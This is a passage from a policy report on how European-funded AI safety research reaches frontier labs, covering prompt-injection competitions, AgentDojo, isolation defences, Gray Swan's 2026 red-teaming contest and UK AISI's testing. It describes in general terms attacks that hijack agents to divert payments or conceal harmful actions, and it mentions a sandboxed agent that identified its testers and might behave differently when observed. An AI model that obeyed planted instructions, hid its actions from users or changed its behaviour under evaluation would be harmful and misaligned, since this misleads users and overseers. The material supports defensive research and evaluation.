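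In the second phase, teams attacked each other's defences. They could practise as much as they liked on copies with random secrets before trying for the real secret. A correct answer in a team's first conversation earned 1,000 points. Each further conversation reduced the score by 50, so a team that needed 21 got no points. The first teams to break each defence earned bonuses.

The teams held 137,063 conversations and extracted a secret in 5,461 of them, or 4 per cent. Yet attackers broke all 44 defences at least once. An average success rate can therefore make a defence look much stronger than it is, because a real attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

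All three winning defences used decoys, false secrets that the model could give away. The best attackers worked out which secrets were false and told the model to ignore them. Some also exploited the filters. If a filter changed answers that contained the real secret, an attacker could confirm a guess without using up one of the ten official attempts. Longer conversations also helped attackers. Fifteen per cent of successful conversations had four or more messages from the attacker, compared with about 6 per cent of unsuccessful ones, so testing only single messages would miss some weaknesses.

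The organisers published the conversations and the software for running similar competitions. The data's main limitation is that protecting a six-character secret is a much narrower task than protecting an agent that handles email and payments. It is also easier, because the defender knows exactly what to protect, but every defence still failed.

### AgentDojo

Also in June 2024, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of indirect injection for agents. It came from a smaller team of six researchers at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. Edoardo Debenedetti and Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich had also worked on the competition.

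AgentDojo simulates four settings in which an agent has tools and data. Each setting has a list of tasks a user might request and a list of goals an attacker might have. The test cases are all the possible pairings of a task with a goal from the same setting.

| Setting | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
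| Travel booking | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In a typical banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker wants the agent to send money to another account. AgentDojo places the attacker's text somewhere an outsider could plausibly write, such as the bill itself. When the agent has finished, ordinary code checks the simulated account to see whether the agent paid the bill and whether any money went to the attacker. Some earlier tests used a language model as the judge, but an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge as well.

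The results include three scores: the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it, the share it completes correctly under attack, and the attack success rate, which is the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is met. A lab needs all three, because an agent that does nothing would have a perfect attack success rate of zero.

OpenAI's GPT-4o carried out the attacker's task in 47.7 per cent of cases when the planted message used the right names for the user and the model. The rate was about half that when the message addressed the wrong model. More capable models tended to be easier to hijack, partly because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even when they attempted it.

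Debenedetti and colleagues also tested four defences on GPT-4o. One put markers around outside text and told the model to ignore any instructions between them. Another repeated the user's request after each step. A third stopped the agent when it detected an injection, but it raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer tasks. The most effective was a tool filter, which has the agent choose the tools it will need before it reads any outside text, then removes its access to the rest. An agent that only has to summarise email, for example, can't send any. The filter cut the attack success rate to 7.5 per cent. However, it can't prevent attacks that need only the tools required for the user's task, which was the case in 17 per cent of the tests.

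### Defences built around the model or into it

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which Debenedetti, Tramèr and others wrote with researchers at Google DeepMind, takes the idea of isolation further. It leaves the model as it is and puts a protective system around it that controls where instructions and data can go. The idea comes from operating systems, where a program with full powers keeps its distance from programs that handle risky input. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes the pattern that most such defences share. For a user who asks an assistant to pay the plumber's latest invoice, it could work like this:

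1. A privileged model reads the user's request but not the email. It decides on the steps: find the invoice, read the amount, pay the plumber.
2. A quarantined model reads the invoice and extracts the amount. It has no access to the payment tool.
3. Ordinary software passes the amount to the payment tool without showing the invoice to the privileged model.

If an invoice contains an order to pay someone else, the model that reads the order can't make payments, and the model that plans payments never sees it. Detectors and special training often do well on a fixed set of attacks but fail when an attacker adapts to the defence. Isolating the two models is a stronger defence because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

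The guarantee has limits, some of which Debenedetti and colleagues had already pointed out in *AgentDojo*. A false invoice can still state the wrong amount, and a hotel's web page can still cause the quarantined model to recommend that hotel. Isolation is also difficult when the agent can't plan ahead. If a user says "do whatever my manager asks in her last message", the agent has to follow instructions in an email.

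Other European researchers have tried to solve the problem inside the model. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), who worked at institutes in Austria, Germany and Ireland, including the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, developed a method called ASIDE. Their paper cites Greshake's as an example of the attacks that follow when a model can't separate instructions from data. ASIDE takes the list of numbers that represents each word of outside text and rotates each pair of numbers by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The model then receives different numbers for the same word in an instruction and in an email. After ordinary training with this change, the average success rate of attacks fell from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent on one test and from 45.6 to 28.1 per cent on another.

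ASIDE adds no parameters and caused little loss of usefulness, but the team tested it only on models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. To use ASIDE, a lab would have to change its model's input layer and retrain the model, whereas a developer can add an isolation system to an existing model. More than a quarter of the attacks on the second test still worked against ASIDE.

### Who has used this research on released models

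xAI has adopted AgentDojo at the third level, testing a released model. The *Grok 4 model card* (2025) names it as the company's test for hijacking. The *Grok 4.1 model card* (2025) reports attack success rates of 5 per cent for the version that reasons before answering and 1 per cent for the version that doesn't. The *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) reports a rate of 33 per cent. Different attacks or settings could explain part of the increase, so the figures don't prove that the newer model is less safe. But xAI's decision to release it shows that a lab can run a test, get a worrying result and release the model anyway.

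The first of these cards appeared in August 2025, 14 months after AgentDojo. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government institute, published its own tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet earlier, in January 2025, three months after Anthropic released the model. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how its staff spent several days fixing errors in AgentDojo and adding more serious attacks, such as getting an agent to run a malicious program or send out a user's files. They then worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, to develop attacks specifically for Claude.

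The strongest new attack worked in 81 per cent of cases, up from 11 per cent for the strongest of AgentDojo's original attacks. The teams had developed the new attacks on one set of user tasks and measured them on another, so tailoring the attacks to the test tasks doesn't fully explain the increase. CAISI also tried five kinds of attack 25 times each. Their average success rate rose from 57 per cent on a single attempt to 80 per cent over repeated attempts, which fits the 2024 competition's finding about persistence.

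CAISI published its extended version of AgentDojo for others to use. Its entry in the US government's data catalogue, *agentdojo inspect*, cites both the original AgentDojo and Greshake's paper. The British institute's collection of tests, Inspect Evals, also includes AgentDojo, and anyone can run it on a model with a few commands. Both institutes could use AgentDojo without a licence or a partnership because its developers had published the code.

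The leading labs mostly rely on tests other than AgentDojo. VentureBeat found in a mid-2026 comparison that Meta used AgentDojo for its open Llama models. Anthropic used 129 browser environments of its own, an automated attacker from the American AI security company Gray Swan, and a test from Gray Swan and the British institute. OpenAI reported one internal test, and Google had published none for injection. Among the labs that make the strongest models, therefore, only xAI was publicly using AgentDojo at that point.

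The defence from ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind reaches at least the second level, use in a lab's research, because the lab's staff worked on it. Joint authorship doesn't show that Google uses it to protect any product.

Greshake's paper is harder to place on this scale. Researchers at labs cite it, which is the lowest level, but a lab can't run or install it as it can a test or a filter. Its main contribution was a clear description of the problem that every test of indirect injection in the labs' reports measures. The four levels may therefore understate the paper's influence, although the labs might soon have described the problem the same way themselves.

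### How well AgentDojo has aged

Researchers still use AgentDojo in late 2026. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) uses it for its main comparison of 13 models from six providers, and *RATION* (2026), published in October, uses it as one of four tests of a new defence. AgentDojo's simulated settings and checking code remain useful, but its original attack is outdated.

In July, *aiAuthZ* (2026) reported that two current models resisted AgentDojo's standard attack in all 20 banking cases without any added defence. With so few cases, even a model with a true failure rate of 14 per cent would have about a one in twenty chance of passing them all. In September, *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reported that the standard attack also failed against every model it tested on ten AgentDojo tasks. But when the researchers put a different kind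 of instruction in the same places, Claude Sonnet 5 followed it in 24 of 40 runs.

A low score on the original attack may therefore mean only that a model has learned to resist one well-known text. Debenedetti and colleagues expected this and designed AgentDojo so that others could add attacks, as CAISI did. The test stays useful only if someone keeps adding attacks after the original grants end.

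### The 2026 competition

Gray Swan has tried to solve this problem by paying people to invent new attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

Each of the 41 scenarios gave the attacker a conversation already in progress and one gap to fill, for example in an email or a code file. The agent then took its turn. To win, the attacker had to make the agent do something specific and harmful, such as marking an urgent email as read, and usually had to keep the agent's final answer from revealing it. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the answer for concealment. Concealment matters because most users read only the final answer, not the long record of what the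 agent did.

Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Claude, attackers succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. More capable models weren't reliably safer, and a model's resistance to attack seemed to depend more on which company trained it than on its general ability.

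In the researchers' tests, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on other models in 44 to 81 per cent of cases. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open Chinese model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks that beat the strongest model are therefore the most valuable data, and also the most dangerous to publish. Gray Swan gave each participating lab the attacks on its own models and on open ones, and gave the full data to the British and American institutes. The public received 95 attacks on Qwen that hadn't worked on any closed model. A university can ask Gray Swan to run the full test on a model, but it can't study most of the attacks.

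The success rates don't predict how often real attacks would succeed. Participants had an easier job than a criminal would, because they could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. The organisers also switched off the filters that some companies place around their models. The results describe models from late 2025, and the leading labs have since released newer ones. Gray Swan plans to repeat the competition every quarter with new scenarios and models.

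Anthropic proposed the competition, labs and the British institute sponsored it, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper. CAISI explains in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it will use the data to improve its own tests. Unlike in the usual consortium, the intended users asked for the test, helped to design it and received the results directly.

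Dziemian and colleagues cite both Greshake's paper and AgentDojo. They do not cite the 2024 competition, but one of them, Javier Rando, helped to organise it at ETH Zurich and was working at Anthropic by 2026. Sahar Abdelnabi, who was joint first author of Greshake's paper while at CISPA, had moved to Microsoft by 2024.

### Who paid

Readers can use the acknowledgements to separate ELSA's contribution from those of other funders. The table covers the four works that demonstrated or measured attacks.

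| Work | ELSA's contribution | Other funders |
|---|---|---|
| Greshake and colleagues, 2023 | Part of the research | None named |
| 2024 competition | Part of the research, and travel grants | German research ministry; armasuisse; ETH AI Center; Open Philanthropy |
| AgentDojo, 2024 | None named | armasuisse; Swiss National Science Foundation |
| 2026 competition | None named | UK AI Security Institute; frontier labs |

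Greshake and colleagues credit ELSA (grant number 101070617) with part of their funding. They don't name the source of the rest, which may have been their employers' ordinary budgets.

The 2024 competition had more funders than any of the other works. ELSA and the German research ministry, through a project called AIgenCY, both funded the research. The technology arm of armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement office, supported Debenedetti, and a fellowship from the ETH AI Center supported Rando. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, provided the cash prizes, and ELSA paid for travel grants. The 163 registered teams each received $20 of credit to use the models, for a total of $3,260.

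For AgentDojo, armasuisse again supported Debenedetti, and the Swiss National Science Foundation funded Jie Zhang under grant 214838. Horizon Europe requires grant holders to acknowledge EU funding in their publications, and the paper doesn't mention ELSA, which is fairly good evidence that ELSA didn't pay for the work. Debenedetti and Tramèr had worked with ELSA's coordinator on the competition, but that doesn't make AgentDojo an ELSA result.

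### What ELSA added

ELSA can fairly claim credit for Greshake's paper, but the paper probably did not depend on it. Others had demonstrated direct prompt injection in 2022, and some people had already put instructions for chatbots on their personal web pages. Once companies connected chatbots to the web, someone else would probably have described the attack systematically within months. The early warning was still useful because companies were adding these features to products almost every week, and the researchers could warn OpenAI and Microsoft directly.

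The consortium contributed less than its funding did. All six authors worked in Germany, at three organisations, and an ordinary grant to CISPA could have paid for the same research. ELSA's broad agenda helped by letting Fritz's group take up a subject that hadn't existed when the network wrote its proposal. Applying for new Horizon Europe money would typically have meant waiting about eight months after the deadline. But a flexible grant to a single institute would have given the researchers the same freedom.

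The strongest case for the consortium is the 2024 competition, which brought together groups in Germany and Switzerland and paid for people to meet. But the organisers came from only three institutions, including Microsoft. The German and Swiss funders also showed that national agencies can each pay for their own researchers in a joint project without a common European grant. ELSA may have made the collaboration easier to start, but the competition did not need a consortium with 26 founding members.

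The two papers probably used little of ELSA's €7.4 million grant. At its average of about €27,000 per listed paper, they would account for about €54,000. The true figure could be several times higher, since a competition takes more work than a typical paper, but it would still be a modest price for an early description of a major security problem and a large public dataset. That supports funding these particular groups, but it is weaker support for funding the whole network, because the remaining €7 million or so paid for other work.

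AgentDojo is the most useful comparison. Six people at two organisations, with support from two Swiss public funders, produced the test that xAI and two governments later used. They drew on Greshake's paper, so ELSA deserves some of the credit. Even so, a funder that wanted more tests like it would have good reason to give CISPA and ETH Zurich their own flexible grants, with some money for travel and for keeping the tests up to date.

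## What helps or stops a result reaching a frontier lab

AgentDojo reached xAI and two governments because anyone could download it and run it on a model through the interface ordinary customers use. Most safety research is harder to pass on. A tool that reads a model's internal activity needs access to the model itself, and a new training method needs a lot of computing power. Adoption also depends on whether the lab belongs to the project, who owns the result and where the researchers go next.

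### Access to the models

Different kinds of research need access to different parts of a model. The table shows the usual access to the leading closed models, which nobody outside the company can download.

| Research | What it needs | What an outsider can usually get |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak and prompt injection tests | Prompts and answers | All of it, at the customer price |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | The full text of the reasoning | A summary |
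| Tests for dangerous capabilities | A version that doesn't refuse | Nothing without an agreement |
| Probes, sparse autoencoders, backdoor scanners | The weights, or the internal activity | Nothing without an agreement |
| Tracing a behaviour to its cause | Training data and earlier versions | Nothing without an agreement |

The weights are the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. A researcher who has them can calculate which change to a prompt would most increase the chance of a harmful answer, while a researcher without them has to use trial and error. This is why Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that evaluators who see only a model's answers will miss problems. A summary of a model's reasoning is also a poor substitute for the full text, because it may omit the one sentence in which the model considers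 cheating.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products. When a company grants more access, it normally does so through a one-off contract whose terms few others see, and it can influence the timing, the scope and what the evaluators publish. The labs' open programmes for researchers are modest by comparison. OpenAI's has offered up to $1,000 of credit, which pays for more prompts and answers but none of the access in the lower rows of the table.

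METR has had more access to Anthropic than almost any other outside group. For a March 2026 review, METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also supplied non-public material for METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. METR expected changes to the public version afterwards. An outside group with good access can therefore affect what a lab publishes about its own safety.

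Much less of this evidence reaches anyone else. In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (aims or behaviour that their developers did not intend). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. But it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR had seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A university team with only the public version would have been more reassured than METR was.

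The same thing happened in November with METR's assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic justified its redactions by saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. In both months METR had seen important material that the public had not. A further problem is that the company decides what an invited evaluator sees.

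There is evidence on the other side. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents the companies use internally. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Companies also publish some facts that embarrass them. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz lists a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources among the subjects of the August report.

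A consortium still can't plan much around this. It has to describe its tasks about a year before the work begins, and a lab may be willing to show one trusted evaluator things it wouldn't show 26 organisations in eight countries. Brundage and colleagues suggest some ways round the problem, such as letting a few team members read documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also recommend subcontracting or consortia for audits that need more kinds of expertise than one organisation has. Such audits seem a better use of a consortium than most, although the group would probably be much smaller than ELSA.

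Researchers without access to frontier models can develop methods on open models, which are only some months behind the leaders, but the results are weaker evidence that a method will work elsewhere. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues computed attack texts on small open models and then tried them on closed ones. The texts succeeded with nearly 90 per cent of the test requests to GPT-3.5 but about 2 per cent of those to Claude 2. Attacks on an open model transferred just as poorly to Claude in the 2026 competition. Someone at the lab therefore has to run the final test, and a university has to persuade that person that the test is worth a week of work.

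### Computing power

Suppose a partner in a consortium wants to know whether ASIDE, the method that marks outside text by rotating its numbers, works better if a model has it from the start of training. A common rule of thumb for the amount of computation is

operations = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it learns from. A small model with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens needs about 4.8 × 10²² operations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, manages perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the training takes about 33,000 chip-hours. At an assumed rent of €2.50 an hour, that is €83,000.

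One run isn't enough, because the partner needs to compare a model with the change to a model without it, and should train each twice in case a difference is due to chance. The four runs cost about €333,000. ELSA's grant gave the organisations other than CISPA an average of €56,000 a year each, so the runs alone, without salaries, would use up nearly six years of an average partner's funding.

A model with 8 billion parameters is small. Meta reported using 7 million chip-hours to train the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 in 2024. At the same rental price, that training run would cost €17.5 million, more than twice ELSA's whole grant, and the model is now well behind the frontier.

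Plenty of useful work costs far less. Adapting a finished 8-billion-parameter model with 100 million tokens takes a ten-thousandth of the computation, or about €8 of chip time. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that running all 629 AgentDojo cases on GPT-4o costs about $35. At that price, trying five attacks on ten models, five times each, would cost about $8,750, though models that reason at length would cost more to test. The low cost of testing is one reason academic groups have done better with tests than with training methods.

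Researchers can get computing from sources other than their grant. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, lets them apply for free time on its machines. One of these, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips and could complete the four training runs in less than six hours if it ran nothing else. Europe therefore has enough computing for this kind of experiment, but researchers struggle to get a share when they need it. They have to write another application, wait for the result and adapt their software to the machine. A funder could remove much of the delay by awarding computing time together with the grant. That would help only with open models, because researchers can't run a closed model on a public supercomputer if the lab won't release the weights.

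### Membership

No frontier lab belonged to ELSA. Its industrial partners, such as Valeo and Yooz, mostly use AI in other products. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI don't appear to have joined any Horizon Europe project.

EU funding rules discourage frontier labs from joining consortia but don't entirely exclude them. Even when a call excludes foreign-controlled subsidiaries, a firm may take part if the country where it is established approves guarantees that its involvement won't harm the EU's strategic interests. A frontier lab would have to go through this process for less money than it pays one engineer. It would also share responsibility for the other partners' work.

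The research consortium SEMATECH is a good test of how much membership matters, because its members were the intended users of its work. Fourteen American chip makers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, formed it in 1987 after Japanese competitors overtook them in memory chips. The federal government contributed about $100 million a year, and the companies roughly matched it. Many of the staff were engineers on loan from the members, so they could take what they learned back to their factories.

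Even so, the members were reluctant to share their best production methods. SEMATECH soon put more of its effort into improving the equipment they all bought from outside suppliers, which helped every member without revealing anyone's secrets.

In *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996), Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated SEMATECH's effect on its members' research spending by comparing them with other American chip companies before and after it began. They hypothesized that members' total spending would rise if the consortium committed them to research that each would otherwise neglect because its rivals would benefit too, or fall if it saved them from all doing the same research separately. They found that it fell by about $300 million a year.

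Spending may have fallen because members got the same research for less money, which is what they wanted. But the fall weakens the case for the subsidy, because companies that save money by cooperating have a good reason to pay for the cooperation themselves. SEMATECH gave up federal funding after 1996 and continued with its members' money. The estimate also has a weakness, since companies chose whether to join, and the ones that did may have been about to change their spending anyway.

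SEMATECH's experience suggests that companies readily adopt a consortium's results when they are members, but also that public money may then add little. Something similar could happen in AI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work together on safety, and they pay for it. If a Horizon project attracted several frontier labs, the European Commission would have to ask whether the labs would have done the research together without its funding.

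A frontier lab can also be involved without being a consortium member. Google DeepMind's staff worked with ETH Zurich on a defence against prompt injection, and Anthropic proposed the 2026 competition that Gray Swan ran. Neither needed a shared European grant. It seems to help when somebody at the lab wants the answer and has agreed to look at it. A consortium could ask one safety team for a short written commitment to do so, and a reviewer could check for it before the grant was signed.

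### Ownership and openness

Under the European Commission's model grant agreement, each partner owns the results it produces. If several partners produced something together and can't separate their contributions, they own it jointly. Unless they agree otherwise, any joint owner may grant an outsider a non-exclusive license to the result, but it must give the others at least 45 days' notice and fair compensation.

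A lab that wants to use the code for Tripwire, the imaginary backdoor scanner that three universities built together, may have to deal with three legal departments. It also needs to know whether a doctoral student copied any of the code from elsewhere. An engineer with a release due in a month will probably read the paper and write a new version instead, which is usually lawful because copyright protects the code and not the idea.

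For some calls, the Commission can also object if a consortium wants to sell a result, or license it exclusively, to a company outside the participating countries. This right lasts for up to four years after the project. It would matter if OpenAI wanted to buy Tripwire outright. It matters much less for safety methods in general, since a lab rarely needs to stop competitors from using the same test.

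Open publication avoids most of these problems. Horizon Europe requires free access to the scientific articles it funds, and Angelov lists ELSA's papers as open access. The rules don't require partners to release their software, so they choose the licence themselves, and a bad choice can stop a lab from using the code. Google, for example, forbids its staff to use code under the AGPL, a licence that can require a company to publish its own changes. AgentDojo's developers avoided this problem by choosing a permissive licence.

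Publishing a test can make it less reliable, because the questions can end up in training data and a model may then do well because it has seen the answers. Publishing an attack also makes it available to attackers. An outside group can instead keep the test private and run it for the labs, as SecureBio did with its virology test for GPT-6 Astra. A consortium could do the same while its grant lasted, but somebody would need to keep the questions secret and up to date afterwards. There is little reason to withhold a method that changes how a model works.

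### People

A researcher who joins a lab avoids several of these obstacles. They can use the lab's model weights and computers, need no licence for ideas, and know things that papers leave out, such as which settings matter and which promising variations didn't work.

Researchers sometimes move from universities to frontier labs. Javier Rando moved to Anthropic from ETH Zurich, and Samuel Bowman moved there from New York University. Bowman helped write the bias test that Anthropic still uses on Claude, but OpenAI has used the same test without hiring him, so a good public test can spread without its inventors. Hiring the researchers probably matters more when a method is difficult to copy from a paper.

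ELSA worked closely with the doctoral and postdoctoral programme of ELLIS, the older network on which it was built. Angelov reports 3,200 registrations and 1,500 applicants for the programme. More than a third of the applicants were interested in ELSA's subjects, and two thirds were from Europe. A third of 1,500 is 500 people, but another slide in Angelov's presentation gives "more than 300" applications in these subjects, perhaps from a different year. None of these figures show how many applicants were admitted, how many finished or where they went to work, and ELLIS would have attracted many of them without ELSA.

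In the United States and Canada, about 71 per cent of people with new AI doctorates took jobs in industry in 2022, up from 41 per cent in 2011, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024*. Industry includes banks and carmakers as well as frontier labs, and European graduates may choose differently. Some people also return to academia. Sahar Abdelnabi, a co-author of Greshake's paper, left CISPA for Microsoft and later went back to academic research in Tübingen.

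When a researcher leaves a publicly funded project for a frontier lab, the move could do more for the safety of frontier models than anything else the project achieves, provided that the researcher works on safety there and the lab would not otherwise have hired somebody equally good. European governments tend to see such departures as a loss, which is reasonable if they want a European AI industry. CFG, a think tank in Brussels, argues that Europe's scattered resources drive its excellent AI researchers to Silicon Valley, London and Beijing.

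A list of where ELSA's doctoral students worked two years after graduation would be better evidence of its influence on the labs than another count of papers. The list would be easy to compile, because ELSA's members know who their students were and most of those students have public profiles.

### Why a lab would want outside work at all

Frontier labs have reasons to use outside research, even though their own large safety teams know the models better than any outsider. Outside tests are more credible. Some knowledge, such as practical virology, is rare inside a software company. A public competition can try more ideas than a small internal team could. Outsiders may also study subjects that companies have little commercial incentive to pursue.

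Automated research is making some other kinds of outside work less valuable. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported on AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

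A consortium that promises to deliver, say, a new training method against sycophancy in 2030 faces a serious difficulty if a lab's own AI agents can produce a good method much sooner. The lab would then have no reason to wait. Labs also have far more computing power to run such agents than universities do.

However, the experiment was on small models, and a method that works on them may not work on a frontier model. More importantly, the agents had a score to improve because somebody had already decided that a certain behaviour was a failure and worked out how to measure it. Greshake and colleagues did the equivalent work for indirect prompt injection when no score existed and few people had thought about the problem. Finding new failures and building measurements that a clever agent can't cheat look like safer subjects for a public grant than improving the score on a known failure. Universities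 can also use AI agents themselves, and they don't need a lab's permission to do so on small open models.

### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which could change some of these conditions. According to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), it will be an open, non-profit research lab. Its founding private partners have committed €800 million over five years. They include Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the group that owns Lidl, and the American chip designer AMD, which was also a founding member of SEMATECH.

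The participating countries plan to add 100 million chip-hours a year on public computers for five years, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running day and night. At €2.50 an hour, that time would be worth €250 million a year, more than the €160 million a year from the private partners. One per cent of the chip-hours would be enough to do the four-run ASIDE experiment seven times a year.

The governments intend to set up EFAI as a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, which, unlike a Horizon project, is a single legal body that several member states create together. One organisation with its own staff and computers should be able to change direction without amending a contract between dozens of partners. But it has been slow to start. CFG had expected a launch in the first quarter of 2026, when the plan was called the European Frontier AI Initiative, and Telecompaper's *EU countries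 team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* now gives the second quarter of 2027 for the start of operations.

Computing power would change the most of the five conditions, at least for researchers whom EFAI employs or invites. Access could also improve, because EFAI would have the weights, reasoning and training data of every model it trained and could let European universities study them, which no American lab does routinely. The universities would still not be studying Claude or GPT. EFAI's commitment to open science should keep ownership simple.

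No frontier lab is among the partners named in EFAI's launch statement, so EFAI offers no new route into the existing labs. It could instead become a frontier lab itself and use what European consortia produce, but that would take far more money than it has. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), written by independent experts, concentrates on securing access to foreign models because a successful European frontier project would be so expensive.

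One of EFAI's main purposes is to keep AI talent in Europe. If it succeeds, fewer European researchers will take their methods to Anthropic or OpenAI. That could be the opposite of what a safety funder wants, unless EFAI's own models become important enough to make up for the loss.

Safety does not seem to be central to the lab's remit. The Élysée describes the aims as talent, scientific breakthroughs and new start-ups, and MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* lists reinforcement learning, agents, physical AI and world models (systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change) as early priorities. But there are some openings for safety work. An OECD entry from July, *Frontier AI Initiative* (2026), includes governance among the plan's objectives, CFG wants the lab to focus on more reliable models, and ELSA's members have sat on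 an advisory board. The governments could still reserve a fixed share of the chip-hours for safety research before the lab opens, which would be much easier than taking them from other projects later.

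## How other public funding of safety research compares

Governments also pay for AI safety research without large consortia. A research institute inside a British ministry awards grants to separate teams, partly with money from AI companies. A second British agency and the American defence department each put one director in charge of a programme. The US National Science Foundation shared the cost of its safety grants with a philanthropy. Of these public funders, only the British institute has clearly supplied something a frontier lab uses to test the models it releases.

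### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in November 2023 and is part of the British government's science and technology department. It has more than 100 technical staff, some of whom came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. The staff do research themselves, so a new project can start as soon as a manager agrees to it, without a call for proposals or a grant agreement.

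Labs let the AI Security Institute (AISI) test some of their models before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits these tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. AISI has also tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which did significantly better than earlier models at simulated multi-step attacks. If a lab fixes a weakness that AISI found, public research has changed a product, but outsiders seldom learn which fixes resulted from AISI's tests.

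AISI also studies how tests can go wrong. In one experiment, its researchers put an AI agent in a sandbox on their own research platform. Despite their precautions, the agent inferred the institute's name, a human operator's identity and some of the research under way there. This matters to any lab that tests models in a sandbox, because a model that can identify its sandbox may behave better there than it would elsewhere.

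The main weakness of this arrangement is that AISI can't compel a company to share a model. In September 2026 the White House asked frontier labs to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. This stopped AISI's most distinctive work until the labs restored access 17 days later. Although the interruption was short, Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take its access for granted.

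### Inspect and the labs

AISI's most widely used product is Inspect, a free software library for testing AI models. The institute released it in May 2024, six months after opening. A tester specifies the tasks, the tools the model may use and how to score its answers. Inspect then sends the tasks to the model, runs the model's code in a sandbox, records each step and calculates the score. The tester can run the same test on another company's model by changing only the model's name in the command. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, has more than 200 ready-made tests.

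The AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* names several users of Inspect. Apollo Research, a British firm that tests models, gave up its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. METR has built its testing platform on Inspect, and other governments also use Inspect. None of the named users is a frontier lab. Inspect's instructions include commands for testing models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but that doesn't mean these companies use it.

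The best evidence of use by a lab is Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025 and that, as The Decoder reports, is based on Inspect. Petri uses three models:

1. An auditor model receives a short description of a situation, such as an employee finding evidence of fraud in a company's files.
2. The auditor invents the details and holds a long conversation with the model under test, while simulating the users and tools.
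3. A judge model reads the conversation and scores it for deception, flattery and other bad behaviour.

Human researchers then read the worst conversations. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Inspect has therefore reached the third level of adoption, testing a released model, but only as the software underneath Petri. Anthropic supplied the safety idea and may run a modified version internally. AISI has a more direct claim to the third level, because Anthropic reports results from a prompt injection test that the institute developed with Gray Swan.

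Anthropic could have built Petri without Inspect. Apollo's experience suggests that Inspect saves a capable team some months of engineering, a useful but modest benefit to each user. The total benefit is larger because one public team did work that dozens of organisations would otherwise have repeated.

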